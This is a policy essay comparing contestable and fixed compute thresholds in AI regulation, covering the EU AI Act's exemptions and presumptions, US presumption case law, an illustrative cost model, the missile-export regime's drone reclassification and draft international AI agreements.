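A company that sells recruitment software can exempt it if it only removes duplicate applications. If the software ranks candidates by how well they are likely to perform, it profiles them, and the company can't exempt it by arguing that the risk is low. A tool that condenses each CV into a standard one-page summary is harder to classify. This looks like preparatory work, but a recruiter may read only the summary, and if the tool also rates candidates for "leadership", it profiles them.

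The wording of Article 6(3) leaves room for a further dispute. It exempts a system that poses no significant risk, then says this rule applies where any of the four conditions is met. A provider will want to read meeting one condition as sufficient, so that a system performing a narrow procedural task is exempt by definition. A regulator could answer that the provider must also show the absence of significant risk. The regulator's reading protects people better, because a system with a narrow task can still do harm. For example, software that wrongly marks an asylum application as a duplicate could end somebody's case.

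#### What the provider must do

A provider that relies on the exemption doesn't have to wait for approval, but it must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request.

Registration was the main point of contention when the EU amended the Act in 2026. The Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed in November 2025, would have dropped it for exempted systems, but Parliament and the member states kept it. Without registration, an authority would have had to learn of a system before it could ask for the assessment. The amendments also postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers use the exemption.

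If an authority suspects that a provider has wrongly exempted a system, it can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. It can also fine the provider for misclassifying the system to avoid the requirements. The Commission can add or remove exemption conditions by delegated act, within limits, and it can add uses to Annex III if their risks match those already listed. It can't add an individual system, though it can designate an individual model under Article 52(4).

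#### Objections to self-assessment

More than a hundred civil-society groups asked the legislature in 2023 to remove the exemption, mainly because it lets the company with the most to gain decide whether the rules apply to it. The conditions are also vague enough for two providers to classify similar products differently, which leaves the more careful one with costs that its competitor avoids. A person who loses a job or a loan may never find out that the provider had exempted the software involved. Registrations for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a part of the database that the public can't see.

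As a middle course, Parliament had proposed that a provider notify the national authority if it considered its system harmless, and the authority would have had three months to object. This would have been much closer to Article 52, with a regulator checking each claim, but the final Act dropped it.

The best argument for self-assessment is the number of systems involved. A few dozen companies train very large models, so the Commission can read every notice they send. Annex III covers software from a huge number of employers, schools, banks and public bodies, much of it trivial. If 5,000 providers claimed the exemption in a year and each claim took an official two days to review, the reviews would take 10,000 working days, or roughly 45 full-time jobs across the EU. That is affordable, but officials would spend most of their time checking spell-checkers and file converters. Random inspections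 of registered systems would probably catch more bad claims for the same money, provided that the authorities carry them out.

Using the same design for the most capable models would be much riskier. A provider that wrongly exempts a CV-screening tool harms applicants until an authority orders a correction. If the provider of a leading model wrongly declared it harmless and published it for download, no later order could recover the copies.

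### The designs side by side

| Design | Who decides, and when | Who bears the burden | Can the regulator reach cases below or outside the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models above 10^25 FLOP | The presumption applies at once; the Commission rules later on any rebuttal, with no deadline | The provider, to rebut the presumption | Yes, by designating a single model |
| Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers | The Commission, within 45 working days or after an investigation; the duties start six months after designation | The company, to rebut the presumption | Yes, after a market investigation |
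| Digital Services Act, 45 million users | The Commission, by designation once the count reaches the line; the duties start four months after notification | The Commission, to establish the count, but a company that can't separate its users may have all of them counted | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 10^26 operations and $500 million | The law applies by itself; a court decides if the state sues | The state, to prove the compute and revenue | No |
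| AI Act, Article 6(3), listed uses | The provider, before the system goes on the market; an authority may check afterwards | The provider, to document its assessment; the authority, to find a misclassification | Only by adding a whole category of use to the list |

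## Whether contestable thresholds are worth their costs

Under a fixed line such as the Digital Services Act's 45 million users, the regulator has little to decide beyond the count. Under a rebuttable line, it must judge individual cases, which takes time and can lead to mistakes. The effort could be worthwhile because the line may become less arbitrary, and developers of harmless models may save more than it costs to hear the contests.

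### What makes a line arbitrary

The legislature could have chosen 9 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with equally good reason, but any number would be arbitrary in this way, and rebuttal doesn't change that. A more serious complaint is that the line treats similar models differently. A mediocre model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 operations is in the systemic-risk class, while a nearly identical one trained with 0.99 × 10^25 is not. Rebuttal can reduce this unfairness by removing the first model from the class. But a result that depends on which official decides is also arbitrary, and a threshold that can't be contested is better in that respect.

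In 1983, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed why anyone would adopt a presumption. Her formula, quoted in Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), is that someone who knows that p must proceed as if q were true until there is sufficient reason to believe otherwise. This is an instruction about how to act, as Crummey's *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (2025) also notes, and a person can follow it without believing q. Ullmann-Margalit argues that some errors are inevitable when information is limited, and that a presumption settles in advance which way to err.

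There must be a reason to presume a fact rather than its opposite. Either the fact is usually true when a model crosses the threshold, or wrongly assuming it does less damage than wrongly denying it. The EU presumption had both justifications when the leading models were trained with about 10^25 FLOP. The first has weakened as ordinary models have crossed the line. The second still holds if requiring a needless risk assessment does much less damage than leaving a dangerous model unassessed. A presumption can therefore be reasonable even if the presumed fact is often false, as long as the party harmed by the error has a realistic way to correct it.

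In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) group presumptions with rules, standards and delegation as strategies people choose in advance to make later decisions easier and less prone to error. They assess each strategy by how far it minimises the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. They also note that some strategies shift the burden of deciding to other people. A compute presumption does this to some extent, because the regulator starts from a figure that is easy to obtain and the provider pays for the evidence against it.

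#### In defence of rules that misfire

Schauer defends rules that give the wrong answer in some cases. A minimum driving age of sixteen excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. If officials corrected every such case, the age limit would only be a rule of thumb. Schauer would sometimes leave these errors alone because the officials who would correct them make errors too. A procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand cases is better than one that produces ten, even if one of the six is obvious to everyone. Officials may also underestimate how often they are mistaken, which is a reason not to let them decide when to depart from the rule.

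With compute thresholds, one kind of mistake is easier to notice than the other. A provider whose harmless model falls above a conclusive threshold will complain, but if a regulator wrongly exempts a risky model, nobody may notice until the model does damage. Anyone who compares only the known mistakes will therefore overestimate the value of rebuttal.

Schauer doesn't claim that rules are always better. He thinks American law mostly gives rules presumptive force, so that judges tolerate slightly wrong results and set aside very wrong ones. The "manifestly" test in the European Commission's guidelines would have a similar effect, because it would exempt only models far behind the most advanced ones.

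Schauer acknowledges that a decision-maker can't know whether a presumption still stands without looking at the evidence that might defeat it, and that if it examines all that evidence every time, the presumption saves no work. He tentatively suggests that a quick look is enough. That is plausible when a provider's argument is plainly hopeless or plainly right, but a contest over close test results needs a proper examination.

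### When every rule looked like a presumption

In the 1970s, American constitutional law came close to requiring that legal presumptions be open to rebuttal. *Vlandis v. Kline*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973, concerned Connecticut's higher charges for out-of-state students at its state university. A married student who lived elsewhere when she applied counted as out-of-state for her whole degree, and no evidence could change that. Margaret Kline had applied from California, then married a lifelong Connecticut resident and made a permanent home with him there. She had a Connecticut driver's licence and was registered to vote in the state, but her first year still cost $975 in tuition and fees instead of $175.

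The Court ruled for Kline, holding that due process forbids a permanent and irrebuttable presumption that isn't always true if the state has a reasonable alternative way to establish the fact. Administrative convenience wasn't enough to justify the law. According to Bezanson's *Some Thoughts on the Emerging Irrebuttable Presumption Doctrine*, the idea had a precedent in tax cases of the 1920s and early 1930s.

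Applied generally, this doctrine would threaten any conclusive compute threshold in the United States. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations doesn't always make it dangerous, and a state could test the model instead. But as Chief Justice Burger objected in dissent, thousands of statutes have the same flaw. A state that licenses only graduates of accredited medical schools permanently excludes some capable doctors without letting them prove their skill. Justice White agreed that Kline should win but couldn't distinguish Connecticut's presumption from a one-year waiting rule in Minnesota that the Court had upheld. He preferred to give administrative convenience less weight the more important the individual's interest was.

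The Court retreated two years later in *Weinberger v. Salfi*, available in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 75-24c* (1975). To deter people from marrying a dying worker for the money, Congress had generally barred a widow from claiming certain benefits if she had married less than nine months before her husband's death. Mrs Salfi's husband was apparently in good health when they married in May 1972, but he had a heart attack within a month and died that November. A lower court treated the rule as an irrebuttable presumption that her marriage was a sham, and struck it down.

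The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It warned that the lower court's approach would turn the doctrine into a "virtual engine of destruction for countless legislative judgments". It gave the example of the same statute's 60-day deadline for going to court. A late claimant could call that deadline a conclusive presumption that later claims are stale, and demand a hearing on whether hers was stale.

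The Court distinguished *Vlandis* partly by the wording of the laws. Connecticut claimed to charge students by residence but refused to hear evidence of it, whereas the Social Security Act made nine months of marriage a condition of payment. A legislature can meet that test by careful drafting. It could conclusively presume that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are dangerous and require their developers to publish a safety framework, or it could require the framework without mentioning danger. Developers would have the same duties either way. Calling a fixed line an irrebuttable presumption therefore adds little to the case against it. White's approach is more useful because it depends on how much the affected party stands to lose.

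The Court's practical reasons for preferring a fixed rule in *Salfi* only partly apply to AI. The Court cited the large number of beneficiaries, the delay that inquiries would cause for widows who plainly qualified, and how hard it was to establish why a couple had married. A regulator of AI models has far fewer cases, and tests can reveal more about a model's abilities than a hearing can about a couple's motives. However, the Court also feared that the chance of winning a hearing would encourage sham marriages. Rebuttal creates a similar problem because a provider can gain from a low test score.

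Congress had also reduced the rule's over-inclusion by writing exceptions into it. For example, a widow who had been married for less than nine months still qualified if she was the mother of her late husband's child. An AI law could include similar objective exceptions, perhaps for models that generate only video, without requiring anyone to judge each model's overall risk.

### Whether rebuttal only moves the arbitrary point

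Rebuttal also needs a cut-off, so a model just weak enough to leave the class will be treated differently from one that scores slightly better. A critic can fairly object that the arbitrary point has moved from 10^25 FLOP to the word "manifestly", where it is harder to see.

The objection is correct that a cut-off remains, but the new one is better placed because it is based on capability. Models on either side of it differ at least slightly in what the law is meant to regulate. A compute threshold can rank models in the wrong order, as when it covers the largest Llama 3.1 but not the higher-scoring DeepSeek-V3. Exempting Llama would correct half of that error, since DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below the threshold.

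Rebuttal also makes the jump at the compute line smaller for harmless models. If 80% of their providers contest the presumption and 70% of those succeed, a harmless model just above 10^25 has a 44% chance of staying in the class instead of 100%. The jump for risky models should remain nearly as large, because few of their providers' contests ought to succeed. Only designation can reduce the jump for risky models, by bringing those just below the line into the class.

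Letting providers contest a threshold makes the result harder for them to predict. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as law whose content a decision-maker sets afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is the better choice when the same question will come up many times. Rebuttal adds a standard to a rule, which suits a class of a few dozen expensive models better than it would suit thousands of recruitment tools.

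Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. A more complex rule could achieve some of the better fit that people often credit to a standard's flexibility when they compare a sophisticated standard with a crude rule. For example, the Commission could publish a fixed score and automatically remove from the class any model above 10^25 FLOP that falls below it. The Commission would have to do more work in advance, but a provider could predict the outcome before filing.

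Rebuttal makes the law's outcomes less arbitrary but its process somewhat more arbitrary. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how serious the two kinds of mistake are.

### A cost model for models above the line

A simple model compares a rebuttable line with a conclusive one at the same compute level. It divides the AI models above the line into risky ones, which need the extra duties, and harmless ones. Its numbers are illustrative.

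| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of models above the line that are harmless | 0.2 |
| a | Chance that the provider of a harmless model contests | 0.8 |
| c | Chance that the provider of a risky model contests | 0.2 |
| b | Chance that the regulator wrongly refuses a harmless model | 0.3 |
| e | Chance that the regulator wrongly releases a risky model | 0.02 or 0.005 |
| C | Cost of needless duties for one harmless model | €5 million |
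| H | Expected harm from one wrong release | €200 million |
| L | Cost of one contest | €0.5 million |

The chances b and e apply only to models whose providers contest. Rebuttal pays if

p·a·(1−b)·C > (1−p)·c·e·H + L·(p·a + (1−p)·c)

The left side is the saving from releasing harmless models. The right side adds the harm from wrongly released models to the cost of all the contests. In millions of euros per model above the line:

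Saving: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.56

Contests: 0.5 × (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.16

Wrong releases: 0.8 × 0.2 × e × 200 = 32e

If the regulator wrongly releases 2% of the risky models whose providers contest, the harm is €0.64 million per model and rebuttal produces a net loss of €0.24 million per model. At 0.5%, the harm is €0.16 million and rebuttal produces a net gain of €0.24 million. Rebuttal breaks even at a wrongful release rate (e) of 1.25%, or one wrong release for every 80 contests over risky models.

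A regulator would have trouble telling from experience whether rebuttal saves more than it loses. Among 100 models above the line, providers of risky models would bring 16 contests. Even with an error rate of 2%, the regulator has a 72% chance of deciding all 16 correctly. Rebuttal would then appear to have saved about €40 million, although its expected result was a loss of €24 million.

The figure for H is the least certain. It is the expected loss from wrongly releasing a model from the duties, not the damage that every such model causes. If the duties would have reduced the chance of a €100 billion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, H is €200 million. If they would have reduced it by 2 points, H is €2 billion and the regulator can accept only one wrong release in 800.

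#### How badly the line fits

The tolerable error rate also depends heavily on how many harmless models are above the line.

| Harmless share of models above the line | Highest error rate e at which rebuttal breaks even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| Two thirds | 11.8% |

Rebuttal is therefore most valuable when the threshold is out of date. If Erben and colleagues are right that 10^25 already captures too many models, the harmless share is probably well above 20%, and a reasonably careful regulator should do more good than harm by allowing rebuttal. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, there would be fewer harmless models to release, so rebuttal would be less valuable.

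Raising the line is also the main alternative to hearing contests. Suppose 60 models are above the line, 40 of them harmless. A higher line that released 35 of the harmless ones would save €175 million without any contests, while rebuttal would yield a net gain of €90 million, using the values in the model and an error rate of 0.5%. But if the higher line also released a single risky model, it would produce a net loss of €25 million. Raising the line is better only if the regulator is fairly confident that the models between the old and new lines are harmless.

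#### How strict the standard should be

A regulator can't choose b and e separately, because a stricter standard of proof makes it refuse more harmless models and release fewer risky ones. Suppose it combines all the evidence about a model into one harmlessness score. Scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 0 for risky models, a mean of 3 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The regulator releases a model if its score is above a cut-off.

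| Cut-off | Harmless models wrongly refused | Risky models wrongly released | Net gain per model, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 6.7% | −1.55 |
| 2.0 | 16% | 2.3% | −0.21 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.19 |
| 3.0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 4.0 | 84% | 0.003% | −0.03 |

Half the contests in the calculation concern harmless models, so a cut-off of 1.5 amounts to deciding on the balance of the evidence. That cut-off does badly because a wrong release costs 40 times as much as a wrong refusal. The best cut-off is about 2.7, where the regulator releases a model only if it is about 98% likely to be harmless. This result supports a standard like the "high degree of plausibility" that the General Court requires of digital gatekeepers, but not a demand for conclusive proof. At a cut-off of 4.0, the regulator releases so few models that the contests cost more than they save.

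Better tests help more than any adjustment to the standard. If harmless models scored an average of 4 instead of 3, a regulator using a cut-off of 2.5 would refuse only 7% of them, and the net gain would double to €0.39 million.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts only AI models above the threshold, and this favours rebuttal. Providers will tell the regulator when the threshold wrongly covers their models, but the regulator has to find the models it wrongly leaves out. Over time, the regulated class is therefore likely to lose models through contests faster than it gains them through designation.

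Widening a rule may also meet more resistance than narrowing it. In Schauer's example of a restaurant that bans dogs, admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest exception, while extending the ban to bears and pigs seems a larger claim of authority. He cautions that this impression assumes that wrongly using official power is worse than wrongly failing to use it. That assumption is doubtful for a model that could help build a weapon.

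#### Staff

With the illustrative numbers, finding one risky model below the line is worth as much as exempting 40 harmless models above it. A hundred models above the line would produce 32 contests and €56 million in savings. If those contests took up so much staff time that the AI Office missed just one risky model below the line, the €200 million loss would far exceed the savings.

The workload could grow considerably. If the 200 or so large models that Epoch AI projected for 2030 were all on the EU market and providers contested at the same rates, there would be 64 contests. At 60 working days each, these would occupy 17 or 18 people for a year. Hiring them would cost little compared with the harm from one wrong release, but the work requires scarce technical skills, and the companies being assessed can usually pay more. An understaffed office may start accepting a provider's test results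 without repeating them, or refusing every argument that takes effort to check.

#### Legal budgets

The model holds the rate of contests fixed, but a provider will usually weigh the expected benefit of a contest against its cost. Suppose the provider of a risky AI model has a 2% chance of winning and would pay €0.3 million to file. If winning would save it €5 million, the expected benefit is €0.1 million, which is less than the cost of filing. If winning would save it €50 million, the expected benefit is €1 million, so filing makes sense even though the case is weak. The developers with the most to save are likely to be the largest, whose models are often the most capable.

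If 80% of the providers of risky models contest instead of 20%, the tolerable error rate falls from 1.25% to 0.125%. A large provider can also commission many evaluations and file only the favourable ones, while a small company with a harmless model may not contest because it can't spare the engineers. Heim and Koessler expect falling computing costs and better algorithms to bring more companies with few resources above any fixed line, so this inequality will probably grow.

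#### Political pressure

Schauer values rules largely because they allocate power. Under a conclusive threshold, the legislature, or whoever is authorized to change the number, decides which models are in the class. Rebuttal and designation give the Commission power over individual companies, and people will try to influence how it uses that power.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker and colleagues report that earlier critics expected the compute threshold and the undefined capability benchmarks to lead to uneven, politically influenced designations. They also discuss another critic, who raises constitutional concerns about how much discretion EU law delegates, and to whom. There is no public record yet to check these predictions against.

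Still, a presumption gives governments a clear incentive to lobby over individual decisions. To protect a domestic AI company from a conclusive threshold, a government has to press for a different number, which would visibly benefit every company near the threshold. Under a presumption, it needs only one favourable decision, which the Commission may never announce. A government might also want the Commission to designate a foreign competitor's model, or to avoid designating it during a trade dispute. A published number limits this pressure, though politicians chose the number.

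#### Delay

The €5 million saving holds only if a successful contest spares the provider all the needless work, but in the EU the duties continue until the Commission decides. If the provider has done half the work by then, the saving per model above the line falls from €0.56 million to €0.28 million, and the tolerable error rate to about 0.4%. If it has done 71% or more, contests cost more than they save even if the regulator never releases a risky model.

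A provider that contests a threshold must describe its model in detail, so the regulator gains information even if it rejects the challenge. Rebuttal can also reward a developer for making a model less dangerous, for instance by leaving detailed virology out of the training data. Under a threshold that cannot be contested, the only technical way to avoid designation is to use less compute. But rebuttal may reduce the pressure to update an outdated threshold, since the providers with the strongest complaints can win individual exemptions.

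### Design choices that reduce the costs

The provider should carry the burden of proof. It has the training records and knows the model best, and a regulator that had to prove high capability in every case would lose much of the benefit of the presumption. This puts small providers at a disadvantage, which the regulator can reduce by running a standard set of tests itself and sharing the results before the provider replies. Such tests cost a few thousand euros, compared with €0.5 million for a contest.

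A published safe harbour would help with easy cases. The Commission could announce that a model at least two years behind the leaders on a common capability scale will normally leave the class, unless there is specific evidence of danger. This applies Kaplow's point about complex rules. Providers of plainly ordinary models would know what to expect, and officials would have more time for difficult cases. Providers would try to qualify for the safe harbour, so the scores that decide eligibility should come from the regulator's tests, not the provider's.

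Keeping the duties in force during a contest is a sound default. If filing a contest suspended them, providers of risky models could delay compliance for months with arguments they expected to lose, and c would rise. The default burdens providers of harmless models, but part of that burden is avoidable. Heim and Koessler accept that a law may base precautionary measures on compute alone if it can lift them later when they prove unnecessary. A regulator could lift them in stages. Cybersecurity and incident reporting should continue until the final decision, because nobody can undo a theft of the model. Once a draft decision favours the provider, the regulator could suspend the more expensive evaluations.

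Deadlines limit delay, but their effect depends largely on what happens when the regulator misses one. If the model automatically left the class, a provider could send a small regulator more documents than it could review in time. An automatic denial would let the regulator refuse every request by doing nothing. It would be better to keep the model in the class, require the regulator to explain the delay in writing, and let the provider ask a court to order a decision. The period should start when the provider submits test results for the finished model, since a deadline that runs from the first notice might force a decision based on forecasts. The Digital Markets Act's 45 working days would be a reasonable starting point.

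A release also shouldn't be permanent. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning, one such method, usually takes about 1% of the pre-training compute. A model that deserved release in January could therefore be much more capable by summer. The EU guidelines require the provider to report substantial changes, but a provider that has just escaped the duties has little reason to look for them. A fixed review after six or twelve months would catch changes that the provider overlooked or chose not to report. Each review would add to L, so the regulator should keep reviews of unaltered models short.

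Publishing reasons for every acceptance and refusal would ease several problems with contestable thresholds. Later providers could see which arguments work and abandon the hopeless ones. The standard would gradually gain some of the predictability of a rule, and a government that had obtained a favour for one company would have to expect others to cite the decision. Full publication could reveal trade secrets or show developers exactly how weak a model must look, but a summary could leave out the architecture and the test questions. It could still give the model's name, the ground for the decision and the range of the model's scores. An outside researcher who got much better results from the same model could then tell the regulator that it had probably made a mistake.

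## Whether states could use such presumptions in an AI agreement

A company that contests the EU presumption argues its case before the Commission and can then go to court. If states agreed on a compute limit for AI, the party contesting it might be the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept a regulator above it. Their agreement would have to settle who hears a challenge, what evidence counts, and which rule applies until the challenge is decided. States already use a strong presumption without a common judge to limit the spread of missiles, and have done so since 1987.

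### Half a tonne over 300 kilometres

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among 35 states about exports of missiles, drones and related technology. According to NTI, its seven founders defined a nuclear-capable missile as one that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. Complete systems that meet this threshold belong to Category I, and members apply a strong presumption against exporting them. NASA's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Overview* describes the regime as a non-binding accord.

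The MTCR guidelines make this presumption hard to defeat. It applies to Category I exports "regardless of their purpose", so it covers even a large rocket bought to launch satellites. A government may approve a Category I export only on rare occasions. It must first obtain binding promises from the buyer's government about how the item will be used, and it must take responsibility for seeing that they are kept. The guidelines allow no exceptions for exporting factories that make Category I items, so that ban is a conclusive rule rather than a presumption.

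Governments can also stop exports below the line. They review the lesser items on the control list, known as Category II, case by case. If a government judges that a missile of any size is intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of refusal applies. An exporter also needs permission for an unlisted item once its authorities have warned that the item may be meant for such a system. These powers serve much the same purpose as designation under the AI Act.

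But each government judges its own exceptions. The guidelines leave the decision to its "sole and sovereign judgement", and members take no licensing decisions as a group, according to the MTCR handbook (2017). A member that thinks another has approved a sale too easily can protest, but there is no body it can appeal to. The export stays blocked while an application is pending, which restrains companies but not the government that decides.

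### How the United States reclassified its drones

The line caught large drones as well as missiles. Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that many drones technically met the definition but posed no threat of nuclear delivery, and he called the regime "gravely out of date" as applied to them. This is the usual complaint about an over-inclusive threshold, and it had some merit. The guidelines have never covered crewed aircraft, although an F-16 can carry a much heavier load than a Reaper drone.

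On 24 July 2020, the United States adopted on its own a policy similar to one it had proposed in March 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* reported that the United States would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. This removed the strong presumption of refusal for those drones. The Biden administration kept the policy.

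In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing drone exports the way it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) described this as a way to sidestep the regime. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

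The United States could have argued for an exception for each drone sale, but regular sales to several countries would have been hard to describe as "rare occasions". That may be why it instead changed which items the presumption covered. An AI company in the EU can't do the same, because it has no power to decide which types of model are covered.

A neutral panel might have accepted the American argument about slow drones, but the United States decided the question itself, and it also made the drones and wanted to sell them. The policy also became less predictable. The 2020 version used a speed limit that outsiders could check, whereas the Washington Institute noted that it was unclear whether the 2025 reinterpretation would come with clear principles on which drones the United States would export, and to whom.

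The presumption probably still had some effect, since the United States announced and defended each change and took more than seven years to get from its first proposal to the 2025 policy. But the presumption could not stop a determined government. Some American analysts now question whether the rule has the right purpose, and no rebuttal procedure can settle that disagreement. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that spreading more capable American missiles and drones to chosen countries is part of the solution.

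A fixed line with no one to judge exceptions would also have been open to reinterpretation, since a government can decide what counts as a drone, but other members could more easily have called that a breach. With a presumption, Ford could instead present the new policy as a responsible way of implementing it.

### Compute limits in draft AI agreements

The published drafts of international AI agreements come from researchers, not governments. The most detailed is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with three limits:

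- Training runs above 10^22 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of a finished model is banned above 10^23 operations.
- All training is banned above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold.

Nobody needs permission below 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips as roughly the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Those chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24.

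The ban's presumption is conclusive. Unauthorised training that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and the draft has no procedure for proving otherwise. A new protein model that used as much compute as the largest ESM3, about 1.07 × 10^24 operations, would be just over the limit. If it were trained without authorisation, the agreement would treat its developer as trying to build a superintelligence.

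That assumption matters because another article in the draft lets states take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against activities that are aimed at superintelligence and violate the agreement. Because the aim is assumed, a state that wants to act needs credible evidence only of the unauthorised run. The action must still be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions.

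The protein developer can seek permission beforehand. The agreement's technical body can authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, including for runs above 10^24. For safe uses between 10^22 and 10^24, it can create a presumption of approval. It is unclear how much this presumption would help, because inspectors from both the United States and China must still approve each run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse.

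The technical body can intervene in activity below the ban's compute threshold. It can pause an approved run that shows worrying capabilities, and it can restrict research into more efficient training regardless of how much compute the research uses. In an emergency, its director-general can change the compute limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it.

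*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a softer limit. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the proposal, models above the compute threshold would face rigorous oversight and audits instead of a ban. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the audit by arguing that its model is harmless, but it could make that argument during the audit. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have regulated models above one threshold and banned those above a higher one.

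The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that relies more on transparency. Each country can see how the other uses its chips and can destroy the other's computing capacity, but would lose its own by doing so. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release, and regulators in the two countries disagree about whether it is safe. The two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. One *AI 2040* author replied that handling such cases one by one would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invited better proposals.

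| Draft | Is the limit conclusive? | Can anyone contest it? | Can the overseers reach activity below it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Yes, training above 10^24 is banned | Only by getting an exception first or disputing the facts | Yes, through approvals above 10^22, research limits and emergency changes | The technical body, subject to a veto by the United States or China |
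| Conditional safety treaty | Yes for the audit, but not for a pause | A developer can argue its case in the audit | Oversight starts at the threshold | A network of AI safety institutes |
| *AI 2040* | Its compute caps apply to private use of AI; states negotiate limits on training methods | States can, by bargaining | Yes, states can object to a method at any scale | Governments, according to their bargaining power |

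### When the accused has a veto

Suppose China suspects that an American company has secretly trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China notifies the United States, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain within five days. If China isn't satisfied, it can ask the agreement's executive council for a short-notice inspection. The United States would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision.

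However, the council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, the two states with the most advanced AI. The articles on the council and on disputes don't require an accused member to abstain, so the United States could block the inspection and then block a finding that it broke the agreement. China could do the same if it were accused. A state outside the council, such as France, could not block either decision.

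After a deadlock, China would have to rely on its own intelligence. It could take protective action if it thought the evidence credible, and the council would review the action afterwards, though China could presumably block any criticism. Each side would judge its own case, as under the MTCR, but here a mistake could lead to an attack on a data centre.

Another obstacle is that a state contesting a presumption would have to show its test results to a rival, whereas a company contesting the EU presumption shows them to a regulator. The draft partly addresses this by having the technical body test models in secure facilities, without giving other states access to the models. But the technical body must pass all the information it receives or generates to the United States and China, so a state that proved its model harmless would also reveal how capable the model was.

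An independent panel would help if both countries accepted it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* cites the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as an example of what an agreement should supply, but doubts that any tiebreaker could satisfy both sides. The trade system is also vulnerable to obstruction. Its appeal body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

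### A breach that everyone can recognise

The best reason for states to use a fixed threshold is that they can agree on when someone has crossed it. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over what vaguer language means, and cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

A clear line also makes threats more credible. In *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic notes that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows the other has that ability. If the warning came from a panel of experts who often disagreed, deterrence would be much weaker. A rebuttable limit would make enforcement depend on something like that panel.

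A numerical limit can still be disputed when compliance is hard to measure. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit, based on seismic estimates that other experts thought were too high. Compute may be harder to measure from a distance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that aren't yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained.

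Even a small gap in monitoring could matter. According to *Introducing Plan A*, inspections under the AI Futures Project's plan would let the United States confirm that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit. Suppose a country had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and hid the other 1.5% in one place. Using the same assumptions as for the sixteen chips, which put each H100 at about 10^15 useful operations a second:

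150,000 chips × 10^15 = 1.5 × 10^20 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (1.5 × 10^20) ≈ 6,700 seconds, or just under two hours

A rebuttable limit would be no better at finding those chips. The fixed line has a real advantage for declared data centres, where inspectors can check the code and the hardware, but a much smaller one for secret projects.

A fixed threshold can also become too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need 10^24 in about two years, and the ban would no longer cover it. Their draft therefore also restricts research and allows emergency changes to the limits. Those powers bring back some of the discretion that a fixed number was supposed to avoid.

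### Fewer harmless violations

A rebuttable presumption would turn fewer harmless activities into violations than a fixed threshold would. This matters more between states than in the EU, where the developer of a harmless model may waste money on risk assessments. Under an agreement that permits sabotage, mistaking a medical model for an attempt at superintelligence could start a conflict. A rule that repeatedly restricts harmless work may also lose support, as the MTCR's threshold did when it covered drones.

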